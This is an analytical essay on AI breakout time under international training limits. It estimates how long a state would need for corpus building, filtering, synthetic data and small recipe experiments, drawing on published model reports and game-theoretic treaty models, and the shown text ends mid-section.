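# Training data, software and post-training in estimates of AI breakout time

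## Breakout time and the steps that are not hardware

AI breakout time is how long a state would need to obtain a model prohibited by a limit on AI training, after deciding to abandon or secretly break that limit. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time means how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more, so that other governments could notice a violation and react before it succeeded.

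Most discussion of AI breakout concerns how many chips a state has, whether it could make more, and how fast it could build a data center. This focus is reasonable because training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) takes many thousands of specialized processors, few companies can make them, and a large data center is hard to hide. But a state may already have the chips, perhaps serving ordinary chatbots under inspection. Its breakout time then depends partly on how long the other preparations for the prohibited model take. If they take months, other governments have months longer to react than a count of chips would suggest, unless the state can do that work quietly beforehand.

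### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To make one, developers first assemble a corpus, the text the model will learn from. They gather web pages, computer code, books and scientific papers, strip out menus and markup, delete duplicates, filter out junk and decide how much of each kind of text to keep. A frontier corpus contains trillions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

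Developers next train many small models, because a wrong setting discovered late in the large run could waste weeks of expensive training. In an ablation, they change one ingredient, such as the share of code in the corpus, and measure the effect. They also train a series of models of increasing size and extrapolate from the results to the large one. These tests produce a recipe, which specifies the design of the network, the data mixture and the training settings. Many recipes now use a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the active parameters) for each token and so takes less compute to train than its full size suggests.

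The recipe then has to run on a cluster. A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so the training software splits the model and the data across thousands of chips and passes results between them. This software relies on kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a given chip. Programmers write each kernel for a specific platform, so a kernel written for CUDA, the platform for Nvidia's GPUs, does not run on CANN, the platform for Huawei's Ascend chips. The software must also save its progress and recover when a chip fails, which happens routinely on a large cluster.

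Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, begins only at this point. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error slightly. After weeks or months the developer has a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions, reasons and acts as an agent. This includes imitating good examples and practising in reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic grader that rewards success. For instance, a task might be a programming problem, graded by tests that the solution must pass.

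Evaluation is nominally the last step, though developers test throughout the process. In a breakout, a government will also want to use evaluation to find out whether it has the capability it broke an agreement to get.

### The critical path

Some of these steps can happen at the same time. One team can filter text while another writes kernels, and developers can build graders for programming problems before a base model exists. Adding up the durations would therefore overstate the total time. The total depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it, and only delays on this chain push back the end date.

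Here is a toy schedule with invented durations. To "port" software means to adapt it to a different kind of chip.

| Step | Weeks | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the corpus | 10 | nothing |
| Port the training software | 16 | nothing |
| Pretrain the model | 14 | corpus and software |
| Post-train the model | 6 | pretraining |

Filtering the corpus takes ten weeks and porting the software takes sixteen. The two start together, and pretraining needs both, so it starts after week 16. It ends in week 30, and post-training ends in week 36. Halving the filtering time to five weeks would not shorten the project, because the software would still take until week 16. Halving the porting time to eight weeks would shorten the project by six weeks, to 30, because pretraining could then start after week 10, when the corpus is ready.

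The more important change for breakout is finishing a step before the clock starts. A state that has both a finished corpus and working software on the day it decides needs 20 more weeks, while one that has only the corpus still needs the full 36. In this schedule, a treaty that slowed corpus-building would lengthen breakout time only if it added more than six weeks to that step.

### How long the training run takes

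Pretraining is the one step whose length follows from a formula. The size of a run is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. The rule is close for pretraining, though it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. It does not fit reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

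DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, gives a figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model.

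The second formula turns this into time:

run time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × MFU × share of time running)

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that is used for the model's own calculations. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data, communicates with other chips or repeats work. The last factor covers hours when the whole run is stopped after a failure.

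Suppose a state trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ninety times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, on 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the cluster runs 90 percent of the time. The run takes 110 days at an MFU of 35 percent, but 193 days if poorly adapted software lowers the MFU to 20 percent. Bad software can therefore delay a breakout without preventing it. If two months of work on the kernels would raise the MFU from 20 to 35 percent, doing that work before starting the run would finish it about three weeks sooner than starting at once. If the work took four months, the state would finish sooner by starting at once, and it could still improve the kernels during the run.

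Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster in less precise ones. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* applies the same arithmetic to a US national project: chips equal to 27 million H100s, used for 100 days, give around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That works out to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, more than an H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate seems to require 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is about double, and an optimistic utilization of around two thirds.

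In these two formulas, the number of chips and their peak speed are the hardware terms. The tokens come from the corpus, and MFU and running time depend largely on the software. Neither formula includes the recipe, though it determines how capable a model trained with a given number of FLOP will be.

### What existing estimates count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that favors a halt to frontier AI development, defines breakout time in its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, as "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest". The agenda's open questions about breakout time concern hardware, such as how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip like the H100 and how fast a state could build a covert data center. The agenda also discusses data quality and post-training, but as factors in deciding how much computing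 to monitor, not as work that takes time.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) makes the same omission when it recommends how much notice a country should give before withdrawing from a treaty. Finke considers a state outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months and the fastest frontier data center so far took about 4, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is a reasonable lower bound on construction time, but it leaves out everything that happens between switching on the chips and having a model. The same method gives zero for a state whose chips are already in a finished building.

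Breakout time can also define the limit itself. A proposal from September 2026 would cap the capability of permitted models low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated self-improvement. That time is measured from the capabilities already available and permitted. The starting point matters because existing models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way should go faster than the fifth before it. The target is deliberately generous because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and governments may need a year to act. The proposal would control breakout time by limiting the number of chips a party may hold and the capability of the models that remain in use. Its estimate combines the effects of data, software and post-training in a single figure.

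The most worked-out model is Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. It has a leader and a follower, six months behind, and asks what happens if both pause and the follower secretly carries on. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Against a halted leader diffusion fades as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes longer than the six-month lag. With constant research speed the time is

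catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months and works backwards to the diffusion that would produce it, which comes to about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The 12 months are therefore an input. They come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy paper of August 2026 from a US forecasting group, which puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and judges that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

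Gan then asks when a pause can hold. Each country gets 2.5 units of value from cooperating, 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating is unattractive only if the average rate at which inspectors detect a secret program, multiplied by the response window (the time in which the other side can still act), is at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing, and at the assumed price that buys at most 0.0556 detections a month. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

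Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a later breakout is faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. It reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile even at the start. Gan says that the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the value placed on survival or control. I think the mechanism is useful, but I would not treat 6.89 months as a real-world threshold.

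The "implementation delay" in Gan's model is the time the compliant leader needs to restart its own program after inspectors find a violation. Gan sets it to zero in the main example. Delays of one and two months bring the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to months 14.8 and 10.9, respectively. The model includes no preparation time for the follower that violates the agreement, so the follower's secret program runs at full speed from the first day. The follower's research speed depends on its computing power and on how capable its AI models already are. Gan's model does not represent training data, software or post-training separately.

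Preparation would make the last workable date later. Suppose the follower had to spend one month on porting before it made any progress, and inspectors could catch it during that month. Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times then puts the date at about month 22 instead of 18.9. The month of porting moves the date by about three months, but only if it comes after the decision to cheat. Porting that the follower had finished earlier, or could do legally, would not change the date.

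The breakout time given for Plan A is much longer. Plan A is the course of action recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive strategic advantage.

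The decade and Gan's 12 months don't really conflict, because they have different starting points and endpoints. Gan's follower has a whole country's computing power and only has to reach a frozen frontier, while the hidden project has a small share of the world's chips and has to go far past that frontier. That small share is still a large number of chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the same group, quotes the project's median estimate for a covert Chinese effort as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before any allowance for detection. With that many chips, and the same 35 percent MFU and 90 percent running time as before, the run-time formula gives about a week for the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hidden chips would probably sit in scattered sites and work less well together, so a week is too optimistic. Still, research and preparation would take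 up nearly all of the breakout time for a model of that size. The follow-up acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about the modeling of covert projects, and members of the team had different intuitions about it.

Two of these sources note that developers can do some of the work before the decision to break out. Finke says that if a treaty has a fixed end date and developers don't expect it to be renewed, they can spend the remaining time preparing. The AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers, and warns that companies might "frontload data generation" by having existing models produce training text and storing it for later. Such a company would have trained no new model, but it would start its next run with part of the corpus already generated.

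## Assembling and filtering the pretraining corpus

The toy schedule gave ten weeks to the corpus. The real time depends mainly on how much of the work a state does for itself, because other developers have already published most of the text that a large run needs. Frontier runs now use 32 to 35 trillion tokens. The leading companies keep their data pipelines secret, but developers of open models have described pipelines of nearly the same scale. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one from the US company Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27 trillion for Soofi S, a smaller model that the German government funded. These counts include repetition. Reflection had 13.7 trillion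 different tokens and used each 1.7 times on average.

### Collecting the raw material

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free web archive with more than 250 billion pages according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). If an average page takes up 40 kilobytes after compression (an assumption), the archive is about 10 petabytes. Downloading it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 93 days:

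10¹⁶ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds

Ten such connections could download the whole archive in nine days, and few projects need all of it. For its Turkish model, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) used Common Crawl's index to find Turkish pages and downloaded only those. Plain text is also much smaller than web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses DCLM-Pool, a public dataset from 2024 that holds the text of all Common Crawl pages from before 2023. It has 240 trillion tokens, or 1.1 petabytes at about 4.5 bytes per token, and would take ten days to download over a single 10-gigabit connection.

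*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that Common Crawl does not visit every page, and that filtering cannot recover pages the crawler never fetched. Reflection therefore added crawls from other providers. A state could use crawls from its own search companies.

Code comes mostly from public repositories. The Stack v2, an open collection, covers 104 million of them. Code needs its own cleaning. Reflection removed files generated by other programs, bundled copies of other people's libraries, and long tables of numbers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Scientific papers mostly come as PDFs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, crawled 238 million PDFs for its open model, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

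### Extracting text from HTML and PDF

A web page's HTML mixes the main text with menus, advertisements and formatting commands. An extraction program, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the main text and drops the rest. *CORTEX* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which one extractor, Resiliparse, was about eight times faster than another, Trafilatura, and models trained on the two outputs did about equally well.

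General-purpose extractors damage technical pages most. They collapse the indentation that carries meaning in languages like Python and mangle formulas. Reflection wrote its own extractor for this reason. The Soofi team instead used a public NVIDIA corpus of web pages about code, for which NVIDIA had already solved the problem.

PDFs cost more to process, because a PDF describes where marks go on a page and may contain no usable text. Developers now use a vision model, such as the one in *olmOCR* (2025), to transcribe an image of each page. Of Ai2's 238 million PDFs, 160 million remained after text extraction and a language check. Removing near-copies left 156 million, and removing documents with private personal information left 148 million. Further filters, such as one that removed documents that were mostly tables, left 108 million. These contained close to a trillion tokens, much of it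 academic text.

The vision models sometimes repeat a phrase or count upwards endlessly on blank or faint pages. Reflection trained a detector that found 99.3 percent of the severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of clean pages. Fixes like this take up much of the staff time in corpus work. Each one is simple, but someone has to read the output to discover that it's needed.

### Identifying the language

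A small classifier can identify a document's language with little compute. Mohri and his co-authors found that an English filter keeps 28 percent of the tokens in DCLM-Pool. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a German filter kept only 0.83 percent of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl release. After all the other filters, 0.08 percent of the original documents remained, or about 1.9 million.

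These classifiers make mistakes, so developers often check twice. Ai2's first detector let some foreign-language PDFs through, and a later filter caught them.

### Removing duplicates

A program can easily find exact copies by computing a hash of each document, a short number calculated from its text, and keeping one document per hash. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so this method misses an article that two sites publish under different headers.

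Developers use MinHash to find near-copies. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hashes every run to a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The similarity J of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals J, because each distinct run is equally likely to produce the smallest number across both documents.

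Repeating this with 112 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers. Comparing every pair of signatures would still be hopeless, since 97 billion documents make about 5 × 10²¹ pairs. The program therefore divides each signature into 14 groups of 8 numbers and treats two documents as possible copies only if they agree on a whole group. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

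With the settings in *MoganBert-TR*, the chance that two documents are flagged as possible copies is 92 percent if their similarity is 0.8, and only 5 percent if it is 0.5. Some developers then compare the possible copies directly. The method scales well on ordinary processors. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports running it over tens of billions of documents in one pass to build a Chinese and English corpus.

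Neither method finds text that repeats inside otherwise different documents. The Index developers found the same drop-down menu of month names 156,000 times. Ai2 searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes and removed 14 percent of its remaining text, but hardly any whole documents. A cruder method, keeping one copy per web address, by itself removed 53 percent of documents from an earlier Ai2 corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024).

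Removing duplicates across a whole corpus instead of within parts of it can also make models learn less efficiently. *LLM360 K2* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the developers of FineWeb, another open corpus from 2024, found this effect. The reason may be that people copy good pages more often than bad ones. Ai2 removed nearly all duplicates and then compensated by repeating the best pages up to seven times.

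### Filtering by rules and by classifiers

Even without duplicates, most of the web is poor training material. Developers first apply simple rules that reject documents that are very short, have too few letters or are repetitive. A trained classifier then scores the rest. The table shows what remained in two large corpora, whose developers applied the steps in a different order. Beam's token counts exclude non-English text, which Reflection handled separately.

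| Corpus | Step | Left afterwards | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Raw web pages | 252.6 billion documents | |
| Olmo 3 | Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion documents | 15% |
| Olmo 3 | Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion documents | 33% |
| Olmo 3 | Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion documents | 77% |
| Beam | Raw web pages | 245 billion documents | |
| Beam | Removing exact copies | 97 billion documents | 40% |
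| Beam | Sorting by subject and language | 111.0 trillion tokens | |
| Beam | Removing near-copies | 52.7 trillion tokens | 47% |
| Beam | Rules | 19.5 trillion tokens | 37% |
| Beam | Classifiers | 9.7 trillion tokens | 50% |

After these steps, Ai2 had a web pool of 8.1 trillion tokens, and it trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of web text. Some earlier filters were much stricter. Mohri and his co-authors found that the full DCLM recipe from 2024 kept only 2.1 percent of the tokens in their pool.

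The rules fail mainly on unusual but valuable text. A page of code or formulas has few letters and many repeated symbols, so it looks like junk. Reflection tested a standard set of rules on the technical web text it had decided to keep and found that the rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of it, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Reflection therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English.

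To make a quality classifier, developers ask a large language model to grade a sample of documents and train a small model to imitate the grades. Reflection labeled several hundred thousand documents this way, and its classifier agreed with human judgments much better than the two best-known public ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, models trained on English web text sorted by the DCLM classifier would need about 1.35 times as much compute to predict general web text as well as models trained on text sorted by Reflection's classifier.

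Running a classifier costs little next to training. Reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, since there is no correction step. Scoring 100 trillion raw tokens with a model of 0.5 billion parameters therefore takes

10¹⁴ tokens × 2 × 5 × 10⁸ parameters = 10²³ FLOP

This is 1 percent of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice the share of machine time is higher, because small models use chips inefficiently. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI labeled 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, with a model of exactly this size. The labeling took 512 AMD chips about a week, or about 90,000 chip-hours. At that rate 100 trillion tokens would take 375,000 chip-hours, which is closer to 5 percent of the 10²⁵ FLOP run than 1 percent. But the 100,000 chips from the earlier breakout example could in principle do it in under four hours. A state could also avoid most of the work by first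 applying rules that need little compute, as Reflection did.

A breakout project would still want to filter its pretraining data, but experiments by Mohri and his co-authors suggest that it could tolerate a fair amount of junk that the filters miss. They trained models on small samples of Common Crawl. Small models did better with filtered text, but once a model was large enough and had gone through the sample enough times, the unfiltered text gave better results than any of five filters. Large models even coped with documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random. The researchers estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, training without a filter would start to outperform training with one at around 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

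### Removing test questions

A model that has seen a test's questions during training can score well without having the ability the test measures. Developers therefore search the corpus for text from the tests they plan to use. Reflection removed any document containing at least 30 percent of the 13-token sequences in a test question. This search takes few resources and removes little text.

Removing text that matches test questions doesn't catch paraphrases. The Soofi team deliberately included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests, and later disclosed that contamination had affected four of these sets. In a breakout project, such a mistake could lead a government to believe it had a capability it lacked, though it would not delay or weaken the model.

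### Rewriting and generating text

Filtering makes a corpus smaller, and developers increasingly make up the difference with synthetic text, which a language model writes. Usually the model turns a web page into, for example, a tutorial, a set of questions and answers, or a mathematics problem with a solution.

Using language models to rewrite web pages has become routine at the scale of trillions of tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA took pages in its second-best quality tier from 110 Common Crawl releases and had a model with 3 billion active parameters rewrite them using five prompts, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA also translated pages from nine languages into English.

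The computing cost follows the same rule as for classifiers. Writing 5 trillion tokens with 10 billion active parameters takes

5 × 10¹² tokens × 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters = 10²³ FLOP

The formula again understates the machine time, since generating text uses only a few percent of a chip's peak speed. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which works out to about 3 percent of peak. An older project called REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed about 352,000 chip-hours for 400 billion tokens, a little over 4 percent of peak. At 4 percent, the 5 trillion tokens would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or three days on 10,000 chips.

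Niklaus and his co-authors trained small models on 21 billion tokens each, half of them synthetic, to compare the models that generated the synthetic text. A generator with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. The format of the text mattered more than the generator's size, with tables and mathematics problems working best. Variety also mattered more than size, and one of the weaker generators began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word.

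Synthetic text can't replace the web altogether. Models trained on a mix of rewritten tutorials and filtered web text scored 14.3 on the researchers' combined test, compared with 13.8 for web text alone and 12.3 for tutorials alone. Synthetic text helped most with factual knowledge and reading comprehension but made models slightly worse at everyday common sense. Some of the gain probably comes from the text resembling the tests, as Niklaus and his co-authors acknowledge. Their models were also far smaller than frontier models, so the best share of synthetic text for a frontier run could differ.

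### Tokenizing and storing the corpus

Finally, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Beam's list has about 152,000 entries. That is too many for a 2-byte number, which has 65,536 possible values, so developers normally use 4 bytes:

35 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes = 140 terabytes

Seven 20-terabyte hard drives would hold one copy of the tokenized corpus. The original text is only slightly larger, and a state should keep it too, because the stored token numbers would be useless with a different tokenizer.

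Before training begins, Reflection mixes the sources, cuts them into pieces of about 16,000 tokens and fixes the order of all the pieces. A separate program can then check the finished data for errors while the chips are busy with something else. A state that wants to do the same has to choose the mixture first, using small training runs. Once it has prepared the data, it can start training from the stored files as soon as the software and the recipe are ready.

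### Starting from a ready-made corpus

Soofi S shows that a new developer has to redo little of this work. About 99 percent of its data mixture is publicly obtainable, and most of the web text comes from NVIDIA, which had already sorted it into quality tiers. The team kept only the best tiers and repeated them. Droste and colleagues list 11 core team members, 5 contributors and 3 technical leads for the whole project. The computing center opened in February 2026, training began on March 24, and the main run and its extensions were finished by May 13.

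Downloading 35 trillion tokens of finished text would take about a day and a half at 10 gigabits per second. Removing pages that appear in more than one source takes longer, but a hurried developer can skip some of that work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public corpora for its small model, applied three light filters and left the duplicate pages in. I guess that a competent team would need two or three weeks to turn public data into a usable corpus.

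There is also enough public text for a run of today's size. The first phase of the Soofi mixture contains about 16 trillion tokens before repetition, so a run of 35 trillion would go through them about twice. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that returns from repetition start to diminish markedly only after about four passes. The limit could matter for a much larger run. By the formula from the previous section, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP spent on 35 trillion tokens implies a model with 1.4 trillion active parameters, compared with 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3. A state that wanted a smaller model from the same compute would need more tokens, so it would have to repeat the text more often or produce more.

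Building a better corpus takes longer. *Essential-Web v1.0* estimates that building a dataset for a single subject, such as mathematics, takes weeks to months. Developers train a classifier, run it over the web, read what it finds, correct the examples and start again. Essential AI's labels are meant to shorten this to hours or days by letting developers select pages already labeled as mathematics. Developers can work on several subjects in parallel, but a state starting from raw pages would probably still need a few months, mostly for people to read samples and change filters.

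A state without a corpus would do better to start with public data than to spend three months improving it. If Reflection's gain of 1.35 times applied to the entire corpus, a run on the worse text would have to last about 148 days instead of 110 to produce an equally good model. The real loss is probably smaller, because English web pages make up only about a third of Beam's mixture and newer public corpora have better filters than DCLM. Soofi S shows that public text can fill a run of 27 trillion tokens, and it scores well for its size, but it isn't a frontier model. It took only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 1/600 as much as the example run.

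Licenses are unlikely to be an obstacle. Some of NVIDIA's synthetic text was generated by Chinese models, and according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer who distributes a model trained on that text must follow those models' license terms. This condition does not apply to a state that keeps its model secret.

### What public corpora lack

Licensed material is the most obvious gap. Genios, a commercial archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals, is the only part of the Soofi mixture that outsiders can't obtain freely. It holds 193 million articles but supplied only 1.3 percent of the first training phase. A developer who avoids all copyrighted text has much less data. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text, as having 2 trillion tokens. A government breaking an arms control agreement might not worry much about copyright,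 and it could order domestic publishers to hand over their archives.

Scanning books would take longer because someone has to turn the pages. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so a million books would add only 133 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of a 35-trillion-token corpus. A state would be unlikely to delay a training run for them, even though books may well be more useful per token than web pages.

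Private material may matter more than public material. Companies hold source code, engineering records and chatbot conversations that no public crawl contains, and some of it shows experts at work over days or weeks. A state can collect this material only from companies it controls, and the legal and technical preparations could take months. But much of it would be most useful late in training or in post-training, so pretraining could start without it.

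Finding enough text in the state's own language is a problem for most countries, though less so for China. The model in *Index SLM Technical Report* was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, with four parts Chinese to five parts English. The Soofi team had so little good German text that it made 8.4 passes through its best web source in the first phase of training. It also added machine translations from English.

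Translation works, but at this scale it takes a lot of compute. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. Better software cut the compute needed for translation from 0.835 to 0.335 chip-hours per million English tokens. Even at the lower rate, translating the 1.36 trillion tokens that went into the twelve main languages in their native scripts takes about 455,000 chip-hours. NVIDIA needed very little of this text to improve its model. The model's scores on Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points after it trained on another 100 billion tokens, only 10 billion of which were in Indian languages. A state can therefore add its own language near the end of training. It might not need to do so at all if it wants the model mainly for mathematics, programming or science, where English text is plentiful.

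### Does a stored corpus go stale?

A corpus prepared years before a breakout could be out of date when the state needed it. The web changes, programmers move to new software libraries, and a model trained on old text would lack information about recent events. If this mattered a lot, preparing early would save little time.

Developers seem to tolerate a good deal of old text. The web pages in *Olmo 3* stop at the end of 2024, about eleven months before Ai2 released the model. Its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its arXiv preprints from April 2023. These dates do not show how much better the model would have been with newer text. The loss is probably greatest for programming, where a model may write code for an outdated version of a library.

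Adding new data to an existing corpus is easy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA added three newer Common Crawl releases to its collection, using the same recipe as before. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it published 173 billion tokens of new code as an extra dataset. The Turkish developers processed Common Crawl one month at a time, first removing duplicates within the month and then removing duplicates of data they already had.

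Ai2 got about 8.1 trillion tokens of English web text from 104 Common Crawl releases, an average of 78 billion per release. If Common Crawl publishes ten releases a year, a corpus that hasn't been updated for a year lacks only about 0.8 trillion tokens, a little over 2 percent of 35 trillion tokens. At 40 kilobytes per page, a release of 2.3 billion pages takes about 20 hours to download at 10 gigabits per second.

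The state could start training on an old corpus and add the most recent text in the final weeks, when many developers switch to their best data anyway. Reflection can replace the part of its prepared sequence that the model has not yet reached, without changing the earlier part. The Soofi team switched to a newer German web corpus for the last part of its run. Ai2 finished preparing its PDFs much later than its other sources and added them to the mixture without repeating the earlier tests.

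Methods for filtering and generating text become outdated faster than the text itself. Niklaus and his co-authors produced more synthetic text than REWIRE with 24 times less compute, and Reflection's classifier clearly outperformed the public ones from 2024. A state that stored only its final, filtered selection would be limited to the text an old classifier had chosen. It could avoid this by keeping everything left after removing duplicates. A pool the size of Beam's, at 52.7 trillion tokens, would take up about 240 terabytes. Scoring the pool again at Essential AI's rate would take about 200,000 chip-hours, or two hours on 100,000 chips.

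## Small-scale experiments that settle the recipe

A state with a finished corpus and a working cluster must still choose the data mixture and the model's shape, such as the number and width of its layers. It must also choose the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between corrections. Too high a learning rate can make the run collapse, and too low a rate wastes chip time.

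Intuition is a poor guide to these choices. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) cites earlier work in which text from arXiv, an archive of research papers, failed to improve models and could make small ones worse, even though scientific papers sound like ideal training text. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts open models, wrote the playbook after training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The playbook advises never changing anything in a working recipe without a test showing that the change helps.

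### A data ablation from start to finish

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmix* how Ai2 found a data mixture for Olmo 3, the open model whose corpus the previous section described. They divide the corpus into domains, such as web pages on 24 topics, and look for the best share of each.

The researchers begin by training many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different random data mixture. For m domains, they train 3 × (m + 1) models, so 24 topics require 75 runs. Each model then answers questions from 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and common sense. Models this small get most answers wrong, so the researchers measure the probability each model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers.

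The researchers then fit a formula for each task that predicts the score from the shares of the 24 topics. A program searches for the mixture with the best predicted average score. The search is limited by the amount of text available, because otherwise the mixture might repeat a small domain too often. Finally, the researchers train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to test whether the chosen mixture works better.

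All this takes very little compute. The small models read about 100 tokens per parameter, or 3 billion tokens each:

75 runs × 6 × (3 × 10⁷ parameters) × (3 × 10⁹ tokens) = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The larger test run takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example run. At an MFU of 35 percent, 64 chips would finish the test run in under eight hours.

In a test with 64 domains, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture reached a given score in about a third of the training steps it needed when each domain was used in proportion to its size. If that factor of 3.05 held for the example run, using the natural proportions would lengthen it from 110 days to about 335. But a state could copy a published mixture instead.

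Developers keep adding and revising datasets, and each change can shift the best mixture. Recalculating the whole mixture for 64 domains would take 195 small runs. Chen and colleagues instead keep the relative shares of the unaffected domains and recalculate only the rest. Over five updates, this took 74 percent fewer runs and kept 95 percent of the improvement. A state that had settled its mixture years before a breakout could therefore add newer text without repeating most of the work.

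### How well small models predict large ones

The method assumes that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80 percent of pairwise comparisons, the corpus that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion.

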